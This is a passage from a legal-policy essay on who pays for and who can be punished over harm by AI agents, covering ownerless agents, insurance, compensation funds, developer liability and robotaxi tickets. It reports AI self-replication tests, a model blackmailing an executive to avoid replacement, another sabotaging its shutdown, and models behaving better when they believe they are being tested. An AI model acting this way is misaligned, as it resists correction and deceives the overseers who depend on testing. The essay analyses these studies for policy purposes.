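An agent can also lose its operator. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), a work of speculative design, describes agents that hold their own cryptocurrency, earn fees and pay for their own computing. Some run inside sealed hardware that keeps the keys to the money even from the person who launched them. If that person dies or loses access, the agent keeps running. It stops when its wallet is empty, but restarts if anyone adds money.

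Spore.fun, launched in 2024, already runs agents that have their own wallets, issue tokens to fund themselves and create successors. Hu and Fangting compare an agent without an owner to a feral animal, because people harmed by either have no owner to sue.

Documented cases of harm by an ownerless agent are hard to find. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, explains that lost ownership is not yet a significant problem because owners usually identify themselves and take the profits. That is persuasive for an agent that makes money lawfully, but an owner whose agent has just caused $2 million of damage has a strong reason not to come forward.

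An agent that nobody controls may still have a legal owner. Suppose the freight broker was one person, who died leaving the agent and a wallet with $300,000. Both would pass to the heirs, or to the state if there were none. In many states, a creditor can ask a court to appoint someone to manage the estate if no relative does. If the broker was a Delaware corporation, the rival could sue it for at least three years after it dissolved, and might recover what its shareholders received when it closed. These rules help the rival most if the break-in happened before the death or dissolution. A court might doubt that an estate must pay for what its software did after the owner died, so a statute that makes operators liable should also cover their estates.

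Fagan proposes a rule for agents whose owner cannot be traced. An agent running on a large cloud provider's servers would belong to the first person to gain decrypted access and take control of it. If an agent is not worth having, the government or a charity could pay a bounty for capturing it. The rule would give the agent an owner who could be held responsible for future harm. It would help the rival only if the rival's claim still stood after the capture. But nobody would capture a $300,000 agent if that meant paying a $2 million debt, so the claim would have to be limited to the money in the wallet.

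For abandoned agents, payment companies matter more than developers. If an agent's wallet holds stablecoins (tokens the issuer promises to redeem for dollars), the issuer can often freeze them without the agent's keys. Bitcoin has no issuer, so if the keys are sealed inside the hardware, nobody can get the money out, and making the agent a legal person would not change that.

### A copy on somebody else's computer

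The broker may be known and solvent but no longer control the agent that did the damage. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* describes tests of whether AI models can hack into computers and copy themselves there. Within a year, the success rate rose from 6 to 81 percent for Anthropic's leading models and from 0 to 33 percent for OpenAI's. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites an October 2026 report by Anthropic that models may be able to copy themselves without access to a data center.

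Those results show what models can do, but don't measure how often they do it outside tests. In the closest documented incident, at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents ran commands on another company's servers. OpenAI responded by stopping its own test runs, but an operator can't do that once an independent copy is running elsewhere.

The broker would still be the obvious defendant for the first copy's actions. Giving an agent broad access and failing to contain it may be careless, and reports of such tests make the danger foreseeable. The case against the broker weakens with each generation of copies. If a copy of a copy attacks the rival a year later, after changing its own instructions, a court may find that the broker's carelessness is too remote a cause of the harm.

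The company whose computer the agent took over makes a poor defendant because it is a victim too. The case against the developer depends on what the agent copied. If the agent copied only its instructions and memory, it still needs a model, and the developer can cut off its access. If it copied a closed model's weights, it took them from the developer or a company the developer trusted with them, which is good evidence of poor security. But if the weights were free to download, the developer had no control over who copied them.

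### An operator with no money

Insolvency is probably the most common of the four situations, because small businesses often fail and an agent is cheap to run. Nobody appears to have counted how often the operator of a harmful agent could not pay.

Suppose the broker goes bankrupt with $100,000 in assets and $4 million in ordinary debts, including the rival's $2 million. Each creditor gets 2.5 cents on the dollar, so the rival collects $50,000. Making the agent a legal person would not increase that amount, since the agent owns nothing. Any money the broker had given the agent earlier would have come out of the same $100,000 or been spent already.

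If the broker cannot pay, the rival's recovery may depend largely on the developer. Suppose a jury finds the broker 90 percent at fault and the developer 10 percent. In a state that makes each defendant liable for all of a victim's economic loss, the developer has to pay the full $2 million. In a state such as Utah, where defendants pay only their own shares, the developer owes $200,000. The state's rule for dividing liability affects the rival's recovery far more than the exclusion statute does.

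### Giving the agent an address and assets

Leibo and colleagues argue that instead of granting personhood, it would not be enough to require every AI system to have a responsible human or company as its owner or guardian. Owners die and guardians disappear, leaving what they call an "orphan" AI. They would therefore give the agent a default legal status of its own, so that victims and officials always have an entity to address.

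The best example offered for legal status is an AI system that businesses rely on to settle their disputes and whose owner dies. Shutting it down would hurt those businesses, but leaving it running would mean that nobody answers for its later mistakes. Legal status might let it keep operating under supervision.

AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) argues that when a capable agent does harm independently, it may be hard to show that any particular human or company was at fault. It therefore criticizes exclusion statutes for ruling out personhood before anyone has tested it. But it concedes that today's language models probably should not be legal persons, and that existing law, possibly including strict liability, can deal with the harm they cause.

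An address gives the rival somewhere to send court papers, but the rival also needs there to be money to collect. Supporters of personhood recognize this. Brensing quotes the scholars Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh, who say that letting people sue agents would clearly require agents to have assets a court could seize. Somebody has to provide those assets before the harm occurs. An operator that plans to hide will not do so voluntarily, and a legislature that can compel operators to fund an artificial person can compel them to buy insurance instead.

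Brensing's own proposal would have an AI system act through an operating company that holds assets and makes contracts. A parent holding company controlled by humans would keep the ultimate liability. Brensing is developing a pilot with European limited companies. Exclusion statutes would not generally block this design, because the companies are the legal persons. The design would help the rival if the holding company had money, but the operators most likely to adopt it are unlikely to vanish.

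An exclusion statute really hurts the rival only in a narrow case, when the agent has money that a court can reach but the rival cannot claim it through an owner, heir, trustee or procedure for seizing assets. A judge in Utah could not then fill the gap by making the agent a defendant.

The other remedies do not need personhood, and they differ mainly in which operators they cover.

| Remedy | When it puts money within the rival's reach | Would an exclusion statute block it? |
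|---|---|---|
| Personhood alone | Only if the agent already holds money that a court can reach and the rival has no other way to claim it | Yes |
| Personhood with a compulsory fund | If somebody paid into the fund before the harm | Yes |
| Registration | Only if the operator it identifies can pay | No |
| Compulsory insurance | If a policy was in force and the rival can find it | No |
| Compensation fund | In all four situations, up to the fund's limits | No |
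| Residual developer liability | If the developer is known and solvent | No |

### Registration and identifiers

Existing technical standards can show that an agent has permission to connect to a system, but not who is legally responsible for it. The registry proposed in *Law at the Speed of AI* would supply that information. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a registrar could verify the operator's identity, record a digital fingerprint of the code and take a deposit that the operator would forfeit after a violation. They would also allow agents to be registered without a human owner.

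A registry would not have kept the freight agent out of the rival's booking system. The agent got in with credentials nobody had given it and was unlikely to present its registration. License plates have the same weakness, since a driver planning a crime can remove them.

A better idea, from Leibo and colleagues, is to require model companies to check for a valid registration before serving an agent. The freight agent needs the developer's model for every step, so the developer's records would link the break-in to the broker. But an operator could avoid the check by running a freely downloadable model.

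Operators could also register false owners. In Hu and Fangting's fictional future, every agent must have a human owner and a designated heir. One agent evades this rule by hiring people to pass the identity checks and posing as its own heir. Stricter checks only make fake identities more valuable. Criminals already pay people to open bank accounts for them. Requiring a deposit would make the ownership rule more robust, because the money would be available even if no real owner could be found.

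Registration should be safe from the exclusion statutes. States already register cars and boats without making them persons.

### What insurers cover and exclude

Insurance could solve the problem of an insolvent operator, but many ordinary policies would not cover the freight case. The standard American business liability policy covers injury and damage to tangible property, and its usual wording excludes electronic data from tangible property. The policy would probably not cover the rival's cancelled orders even if a human had cancelled them.

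Insurers have also been adding AI exclusions. In January 2026, Verisk, a company that drafts standard policy wording, introduced optional clauses that let insurers exclude harm arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an "absolute" exclusion for policies covering company directors and professional mistakes. It would exclude claims based on almost any use of AI.

Other insurers now sell cover for AI. In 2025 Armilla began selling policies, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, for losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, founded the same year, combines insurance for agents with safety audits. A broker might also have cover under a cyber or professional policy that does not mention AI. Pricing remains difficult, and a Casualty Actuarial Society article that discusses Shambaugh's case describes "uncharted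 waters for actuaries".

A law requiring $2 million of cover would have to specify when the policy pays. Many professional policies cover only claims made while the policy is in force. If the broker dissolved and stopped paying premiums before the rival sued, such a policy would pay nothing, whereas one covering harm that occurs during its term would still pay. Enforcement would also be imperfect. About one American driver in seven is uninsured, although almost every state requires car insurance.

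Liability insurance pays only if the insured is liable, so if the broker was careful and no rule of strict liability applies, its insurer owes the rival nothing. Personhood would help here, because an agent that was itself the insured could be liable even when the broker was not. But a legislature could get the same result by requiring the policy to pay whenever the agent does something that would be a legal wrong if a human did it. The policy would name the broker, so no court would have to recognize the agent as a person.

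### A fund for hit-and-run agents

Car accidents raise the same problem when a driver flees or has no insurance. Britain's motor insurers set up the Motor Insurers' Bureau in 1946 to compensate victims of uninsured drivers, and it later began compensating victims of untraced drivers too. Insurers fund it through a levy, so insured drivers ultimately pay for uninsured ones.

A legislature could create a similar fund for AI agents, financed by a levy on model companies. A levy of 0.1 percent on annual sales of $100 billion would raise $100 million, enough to pay fifty claims as large as the rival's. The fund could pay even when an anonymous operator had used a free model on a private computer, a case in which every other remedy fails. If the operator were later found, the fund could try to recover the money from them.

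Fraud would be a serious problem. A struggling company could use its own agent to cancel orders in its booking system and blame a stranger. The Motor Insurers' Bureau limits this risk by generally refusing to pay for property damage caused by an unidentified vehicle unless someone was also seriously hurt. A fund for AI agents could demand server logs and leave part of each loss with the claimant. But if it copied the British rule too closely, it would exclude the rival altogether.

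The levy would also give individual operators little reason to be careful, since they would all pay whether or not their own agents caused harm. That is a good reason to reserve the fund for victims who cannot collect from anyone else.

Exclusion statutes would not stop such a fund from paying, because the payment goes to a human or company and does not depend on the agent being liable.

### The developer as a last resort

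A legislature could instead make the developer pay whatever the victim cannot collect from the operator. The largest developers are easy to find and can afford it. They can also do more than victims to prevent the problem, because they can check customers' identities, demand proof of insurance and cut off a dangerous agent.

Present lawsuits do not directly test whether a developer must pay in place of a customer who has disappeared. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleging that it had endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. That case concerns OpenAI's own conduct rather than a customer's.

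Rhode Island's pending bill comes closer, but it would miss some of the victims who need it most because the developer pays only when the user was blameless. If a careless broker goes bankrupt, the developer owes nothing. If the operator is anonymous, nobody can show what they intended or how careful they were, so the outcome depends on which side has the burden of proof.

A better rule would make the developer's liability depend on whether the victim has been paid. The rival would have to show that it had made a reasonable effort to find the broker and collect, and that some of the $2 million remained unpaid. The developer would then pay the rest and take over the rival's claim against the broker. The developer could pass the expected cost on to its customers, charging more to those without insurance.

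The rule gets harder to apply when an agent uses several models, as MJ Rathbun did. California's Supreme Court faced a similar problem in 1980, in a case about DES, a drug that many companies had sold to pregnant women. Daughters who later developed cancer could not tell which company had made the pills their mothers took, so the court let them recover damages from the manufacturers in proportion to each company's market share. For an agent, a court could divide the damages by each developer's share of the model responses. If three developers had supplied 50, 30 and 20 percent of the responses during the break-in, they would pay the rival $1 million, $600,000 and $400,000.

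Developers that give their models away are the main difficulty because they earn nothing from the user, cannot disable a downloaded copy and may be in another country. Full liability might stop small groups from publishing models, so a legislature could exempt them and leave their victims to claim from the compensation fund.

None of this conflicts with the exclusion statutes, because the developer is already a legal person. Ohio's pending bill would still be an obstacle, because it would protect developers whose customers misuse AI even if the customer was bankrupt or impossible to find.

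## Penalties and deterrence: who can be punished, and would AI respond

A legislature can make almost anyone pay for the harm an AI agent causes. Punishing them for it is harder, because serious crimes usually require a guilty state of mind, which neither the broker nor the developer had in the freight case.

### A forbidden act that nobody intended

Criminal statutes typically forbid a "person", or "whoever", to do something in a particular state of mind. The main federal hacking law, for example, punishes whoever intentionally gets into a computer without authorization. The freight agent got into one but is not a person, and the broker, which is a person, intended only to find cheap freight.

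*A Criminology of Machines* (Campedelli, 2025) borrows a classification that separates crimes committed with AI, against AI and by AI. A swindler who has a chatbot write fraudulent emails commits a crime with AI, which existing law handles well. The freight agent's break-in is a crime by AI, because no human directed it. One of Campedelli's examples of this kind is a program that two Swiss artists built to spend $100 in bitcoin a week on random items from an illegal online market. In 2014 it bought ecstasy pills. Police seized the pills and the program's computer, but prosecutors considered the case against the artists, not the program, and dropped it.

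Courts have long been able to punish someone who commits a crime through another person. In an English case from 1840, a mother gave a nurse a bottle of poison and said it was medicine for her baby. The nurse left it on a mantelpiece, where a five-year-old found it and fed it to the baby. The mother was guilty of murder because the five-year-old was an "innocent agent" who had carried out her plan without understanding it.

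An AI agent can easily take the child's place, so this doctrine already covers someone who deliberately uses software to commit a crime, the defendant Kentucky's planned bill targets. But the doctrine combines the child's act with the mother's intent, and the freight broker has no criminal intent.

Some crimes require only recklessness, which means consciously ignoring a serious risk. If an agent's intrusion shut down a hospital and a patient died, prosecutors could consider manslaughter charges against an operator who knew the agent broke into systems and ran it anyway. Recklessness is less useful for prosecuting the intrusion itself, because under the federal hacking law, being reckless about damage matters only if the access was intentional.

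Companies can commit crimes too. The US Supreme Court held in 1909 that a railroad was criminally liable for illegal rebates that one of its managers granted. Federal courts still attribute an employee's crime to the company if the employee committed it while doing their job and meant at least partly to benefit the company. In 1987 a federal appeals court let a jury treat a bank as knowing everything its employees knew between them. Neither rule covers the freight broker, because nobody at the brokerage knew about the break-in.

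In 2020, before the idea of treating algorithms as employees, Diamantis proposed a remedy that would treat the algorithms a company controls as part of the company's own mind. A court could then find that the broker "knew" what was in its agent's records. The company would remain the only defendant, so this is compatible with an exclusion statute. It is a large step, though, because a conviction would express blame for a plan that no human had formed.

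A legislature can avoid the issue by creating an offense that does not require intent. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a Baltimore food warehouse. He had not caused the infestation, but he had the authority to correct it and it continued. He was fined $50 on each of five counts. An offense of failing to control an AI agent could work the same way, with modest penalties because the degree of blame is modest.

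Regulators can also impose sanctions without proving a crime. In 2023 the FTC settled with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over facial recognition that had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. The company agreed not to use the technology for surveillance for five years and to delete the images it had collected and the algorithms built from them. Losing the software penalized Rite Aid regardless of the software's legal status.

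### Does Tennessee's definition widen the gap?

Tennessee excludes AI from the word "person" throughout its code, so a criminal law that begins "a person who" cannot apply to an AI agent there. For most crimes this changes little, because no prosecutor was charging software before 2026, and convicting a defendant with no money and no body to imprison would have served little purpose. A human who deliberately sends an agent into someone's system is still guilty, because Tennessee's computer-crime law covers anyone who gains unauthorized access directly or indirectly.

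The definition might cause trouble under the state's version of the innocent-agent rule, which makes someone criminally responsible for causing "an innocent or irresponsible person" to do what the law forbids. A defendant could argue that the rule does not apply because software is no longer any kind of person. This argument should fail, because someone who uses a tool to commit a crime commits it personally, just as someone who fires a gun does. Prosecutors would be wise to charge the defendant on that basis from the start.

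Traffic law is a more serious problem. Tennessee's 2017 act on automated vehicles treats a fully engaged driving system as the driver for liability purposes if it was operated properly, but under the 2026 definition, software is not a person. Suppose a car driven by such a system runs a red light. If the traffic offense applies only to a person, the owner can argue that the software was driving and cannot commit an offense. A court might still find a way to fine the company, but the 2026 definition could make such offenses even harder to punish than they already were under the 2017 act.

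Texas closed this gap in 2017 by treating the owner of the automated driving system as the operator under traffic law, even if the owner is not in the car. Tennessee could do the same in one sentence without changing its definition of "person".

### Tickets for cars without drivers

California faced this problem in September 2025, when police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo robotaxi after an illegal U-turn. They could not write a ticket because a ticket for a moving violation names a driver, and the car had none (Newser, *California Will Start Ticketing Driverless Cars*, 2026).

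Assembly Bill 1777, which the legislature passed in 2024, lets an officer send a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer instead. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) sets out the procedure, which began on July 1, 2026, in *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026). The officer can tell the car's remote operator that a notice is coming, then leaves it with the registration papers or gives it to a company employee at the scene. The manufacturer must forward it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer thought the car had endangered someone. A manufacturer that fails to do so can lose its permit.

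The notice identifies who is responsible, but it is barely a punishment. The California State Assembly's background paper for legislators, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), points out that a notice has no specified penalty and that it is unclear what the DMV will do after receiving one. A human driver would pay a fine and, after enough violations, lose their license. The police do not have to send the DMV a copy of the notice, so the DMV may have to rely on the company to report its own violation.

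San Francisco's transportation agency, SFMTA, raised this concern in its comments on the draft rules. It described the notices as a substitute for the penalties and points that human drivers face, and asked the state to make a notice as easy to issue as a ticket. No count of the notices issued since July appears to be public, so it is unclear how often officers use them or whether they have changed how the cars drive.

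California's points system for human drivers would not work well for driverless fleets. The state can suspend the license of a driver who collects four points in a year, but a fleet of a thousand cars might reach that limit within days even if each car rarely broke traffic laws. Basing suspensions on violations per million miles would work better, because the DMV could compare large companies with small ones and both with human drivers.

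Parking tickets don't have this problem because they go to the vehicle's registered owner. Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026) reports that Waymo received 589 tickets in San Francisco in 2024, 4,178 in 2025 and 4,131 in 2026 through July 19. The fines since January 2025 came to $957,008, or about $115 a ticket.

That is strong evidence that the state can fine a company for what its software does without making the software a person, but much weaker evidence that such fines deter. Waymo's Bay Area fleet grew from more than 800 cars in August 2025 to more than 1,200 a year later, so some of the increase comes from fleet growth. But the fines averaged about $12,000 a week, or only $10 to $15 per car. *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reports 577 tickets on one stretch near Pier 39. A human who got a second ticket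 in the same place would probably stop parking there. Waymo could have changed the behavior of every car with one update. It has told reporters that it is working on its parking, but a $115 fine gives it little reason to hurry.

The DMV's power over permits is far more effective. In November 2026 it barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways, according to CBS News's *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026). Three cars had entered a closed construction zone on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic, according to TechSpot's *Waymo pulls driverless cars from highways nationwide after California ban* (2026). The DMV called this "an imminent hazard to public safety" and will keep the ban in place until Waymo corrects the problem. Waymo took its cars off freeways nationwide the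 same day.

The new notices may have had nothing to do with the ban, since a video of the patrol-car incident had already spread online. But the April 2026 regulations make such a measured response easier. Previously the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, and it seldom did. It can now cut a company's fleet, area or hours, or require a human in the car. Another rule will penalize companies whose cars block emergency crews for more than 30 minutes, as Moon reports in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (2026).

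Criminal law has been useful against a robotaxi company when humans lied. In October 2023 a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car stopped, then dragged her 20 feet. The company lost its permit after claims that it had concealed the dragging from the DMV. In 2024 Cruise admitted giving federal investigators a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Prosecutors did not have to decide what the car intended, because the offense was the false report. The episode is also a good reason not to rely on manufacturers to forward their own notices.

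The freight case has no equivalent of the DMV, because running an agent that books trucks requires no permit that a regulator could revoke. If a legislature wanted penalties that change how AI agents behave, requiring a license for agents that can act on other people's systems would probably do more than creating a new crime.

### Giving an AI something to lose

All these penalties fall on people or companies. Some scholars argue that as AI systems become more independent, the law should also be able to deter the systems themselves. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein made the most developed case for this in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024).

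A future AI system might pursue long-term goals that conflict with what humans want. Present law lets humans switch such a system off, retrain it or take whatever it has produced. The system would lose everything if humans acted first, so it has a reason to act before they do. Humans can work this out, so they have a reason to strike early too. Both sides would do better by leaving each other alone, but neither can trust the other to do so. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

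Salib and Goldstein would change the incentives by letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for wrongs done to them. A system that could keep its earnings would gain from years of trade with humans and lose that trade if it attacked them. It would also have assets a court could take. The rights are meant to protect humans, and their argument does not depend on whether the system is conscious.

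AI Frontiers compares this with how the law deters companies, which are not conscious either. A company responds to a fine because the humans in it fear lawsuits, prison or angry shareholders. An AI agent with its own goals would need money and computing power to pursue them, so a court could threaten to cut off its computing power. The article concedes that nobody yet knows whether such threats would influence an AI system.

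The argument depends on the system having stable goals. Suppose trade is worth $10 a year to an AI system, while a single betrayal would gain it $50 and end the trade forever. Let q be the chance, each year, that the system will still exist with the same goals the next year. Honest trade is worth 10 + 10q + 10q² + ..., or 10/(1 − q). That is $100 at q = 0.9, so the system should stay honest, but $20 at q = 0.5, so it should take the $50. The two options are worth the same at q = 0.8.

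Companies now replace their models within months, and a retrained model may have different goals from its predecessor. A penalty that arrives after a two-year lawsuit would do little to deter a model that expects to be replaced soon. Giving the model a bank account would not help much unless the law also guaranteed its continued existence, which would restrict a developer's freedom to correct a model that behaves badly.

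AI agents are also harder to deter if they can be copied. Suppose a court catches one in five copies that commit a wrong and can take $50,000 from each one it catches, so the expected penalty is $10,000. That will deter a copy that cares only about its own account from a wrong worth $5,000. But if the copies share a goal, one of them may accept the loss of its account for something worth $40,000 to the whole group. The law would then have to penalize the group, which means deciding which copies belong to it.

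In later work with Arbel, Salib and Goldstein partly address this by having AI systems act through registered companies. A company's assets stay with the company however many copies of an AI system run it, so a court knows what it can take. This also mostly avoids the exclusion statutes, because the company is the legal person. In Idaho and Utah, giving AI systems themselves a full set of property and contract rights would almost certainly be illegal.

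This argument is about systems more independent than the freight agent, which owns nothing and has no goal beyond finding a truck. For that agent, it still makes sense to aim deterrence at the broker.

### Duties without rights

A second proposal would give AI agents legal duties but no rights. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that developers should build agents that refuse to break the law even when their users tell them to. They worry about "AI henchmen", loyal agents that will commit any crime that serves their users. A human employee might refuse to commit a crime out of conscience or fear of prison, but an obedient agent has neither reason to refuse.

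One proposal would have the law treat an AI agent as an actor with duties but not as a person with rights. These duties would serve mainly as a standard for judging the agent's design. Before a government department used an agent, for example, the developer might have to show that it reliably obeyed the law. Because this doesn't depend on punishing the agent, the agent needs neither money to pay fines nor a fear of punishment.

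This proposal suits present systems better than Salib and Goldstein's, but it conflicts with Utah's definition of personhood, which includes legal obligations. A judge there could not safely declare that an agent owes a duty. A legislature can easily avoid the conflict by requiring developers to build agents that do not commit acts that would be crimes if a human committed them. Only the broker and the developer would then have duties, and the practical result would be nearly the same.

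The technical problem is more serious than the legal one. *The Law-Following AI Framework*, a critique that finds the legal side workable, warns of "performative compliance", in which an agent obeys the law during tests but breaks it when it is not monitored. A regulator that relied on the tests would approve such agents.

### Do models respond to prohibitions and penalties?

The closest experiment on this question is *Institutional AI* (2026), which studied price-fixing. AI models ran competing companies in a simulated market, where they could raise prices by jointly holding back production. The researchers compared three conditions, running each one 90 times across six combinations of models. The first condition had no rule, and the second had a written ban on collusion in the models' instructions. In the third, a separate program looked for signs of collusion and imposed penalties that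 the models knew about in advance.

Severe collusion occurred in 50 percent of runs without a rule and 5.6 percent of runs with penalties. The written ban alone produced no reliable improvement.

That is encouraging for deterrence, but it does not show that AI systems need legal status. The penalties presumably worked because they reduced the profits the models were trying to earn. A fine on the freight broker could have the same effect if the broker told its agent to count fines as a cost. The experiment was also unusually favorable to enforcement because the monitoring program could track what every company did, whereas the freight agent's break-in might go unnoticed for weeks.

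Bans have worked better in other experiments. In a 2025 study by Anthropic, the company's Claude Opus 4 model controlled a fictional company's email, which showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. The model tried to blackmail him in 96 percent of runs. When its instructions told it not to use employees' personal affairs as leverage, the rate fell to 37 percent. That is a large reduction, but the remaining rate would still be unacceptable in an employee.

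Palisade Research, a nonprofit, reported a bigger effect the same year. In 79 of 100 runs, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a program that was about to shut it down. When instructed to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the program in 7 of 100 runs.

These models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may obey better. The Anthropic study also supports the worry about performative compliance. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1 percent of runs when it said it thought the situation was real, compared with 6.5 percent when it said it thought it was being tested. An agent that behaves well only when observed would undermine any law that relies on testing.

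In the Anthropic and Palisade experiments, the prohibition came from the model's instructions, and in the price-fixing experiment, the penalty was part of a game. No published experiment appears to have tested whether a model acts differently when it believes that a court could fine it or take its property. Researchers could run one fairly cheaply by giving the same model the same task and varying only what it is told about who would pay the penalty. The claim that legal personhood would make AI systems more law-abiding is a reasonable guess, but it has almost no direct evidence.

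### Where people put the blame

Penalties on AI systems, even if they worked, might weaken the incentives of the humans who use those systems. People already behave worse when they can leave the details to a machine. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Nils Köbis and colleagues ran 13 experiments, some of which paid participants according to the die rolls they reported. About 95 percent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, but more than 84 percent cheated when they could instead set a machine's goal somewhere between accuracy and profit.

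Those participants never had to tell the machine to lie. They asked for profit and let it work out how to make it, which is uncomfortably close to what the freight broker did. Criminal laws that require specific intent favor people who give vague instructions like these, which is a good reason to judge operators by the risks they took as well as the instructions they gave.

Observers are also more lenient toward companies when a machine is involved. Yochanan Bigman and colleagues (2023) ran eight studies on sex discrimination in hiring. Participants were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a human did, and less likely to find the company legally liable, apparently because they saw no prejudice in the algorithm. This leniency did not depend on the algorithm being a legal person, so an exclusion statute would not prevent it.

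Making an AI system seem human may strengthen the effect. In three studies published in 2024, Minjoo Joo found that people blamed an AI more when they perceived it as having a humanlike mind. Some results suggest that some of this extra blame shifted from the company to the AI, though Joo interprets them cautiously.

Gabriel Lima and colleagues (2021) asked directly about legal personhood in two surveys with a total of 3,559 participants. Participants wanted to punish AI systems and robots that caused harm, even though they did not think the machines had mental states. They also doubted that punishment would deter the machines or give them what they deserved, and were unwilling to let the machines own the assets needed to pay. If jurors think the same way, they might find it satisfying to convict an AI agent even if they don't expect the conviction to accomplish anything.

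The surveys asked what people thought of the idea, but did not test whether telling someone that an AI is a legal person makes them blame its makers less. No other experiment appears to have tested this. The prediction that personhood would shift blame away from humans is therefore plausible but unproven. An exclusion statute might make jurors blame humans more, by reminding them that a human must be responsible, but that also seems untested.

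The wrong person can also be blamed. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the person nearest a system takes the blame for its failure despite having little control over it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors decided a year later that Uber was not criminally liable. They charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who had been looking away from the road. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

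Vasquez was at fault, but Uber designed the test and chose to put one person in the car. An exclusion statute would not have changed either decision. It rules out the software as a defendant and leaves prosecutors to choose between the company and the employee in the driver's seat.
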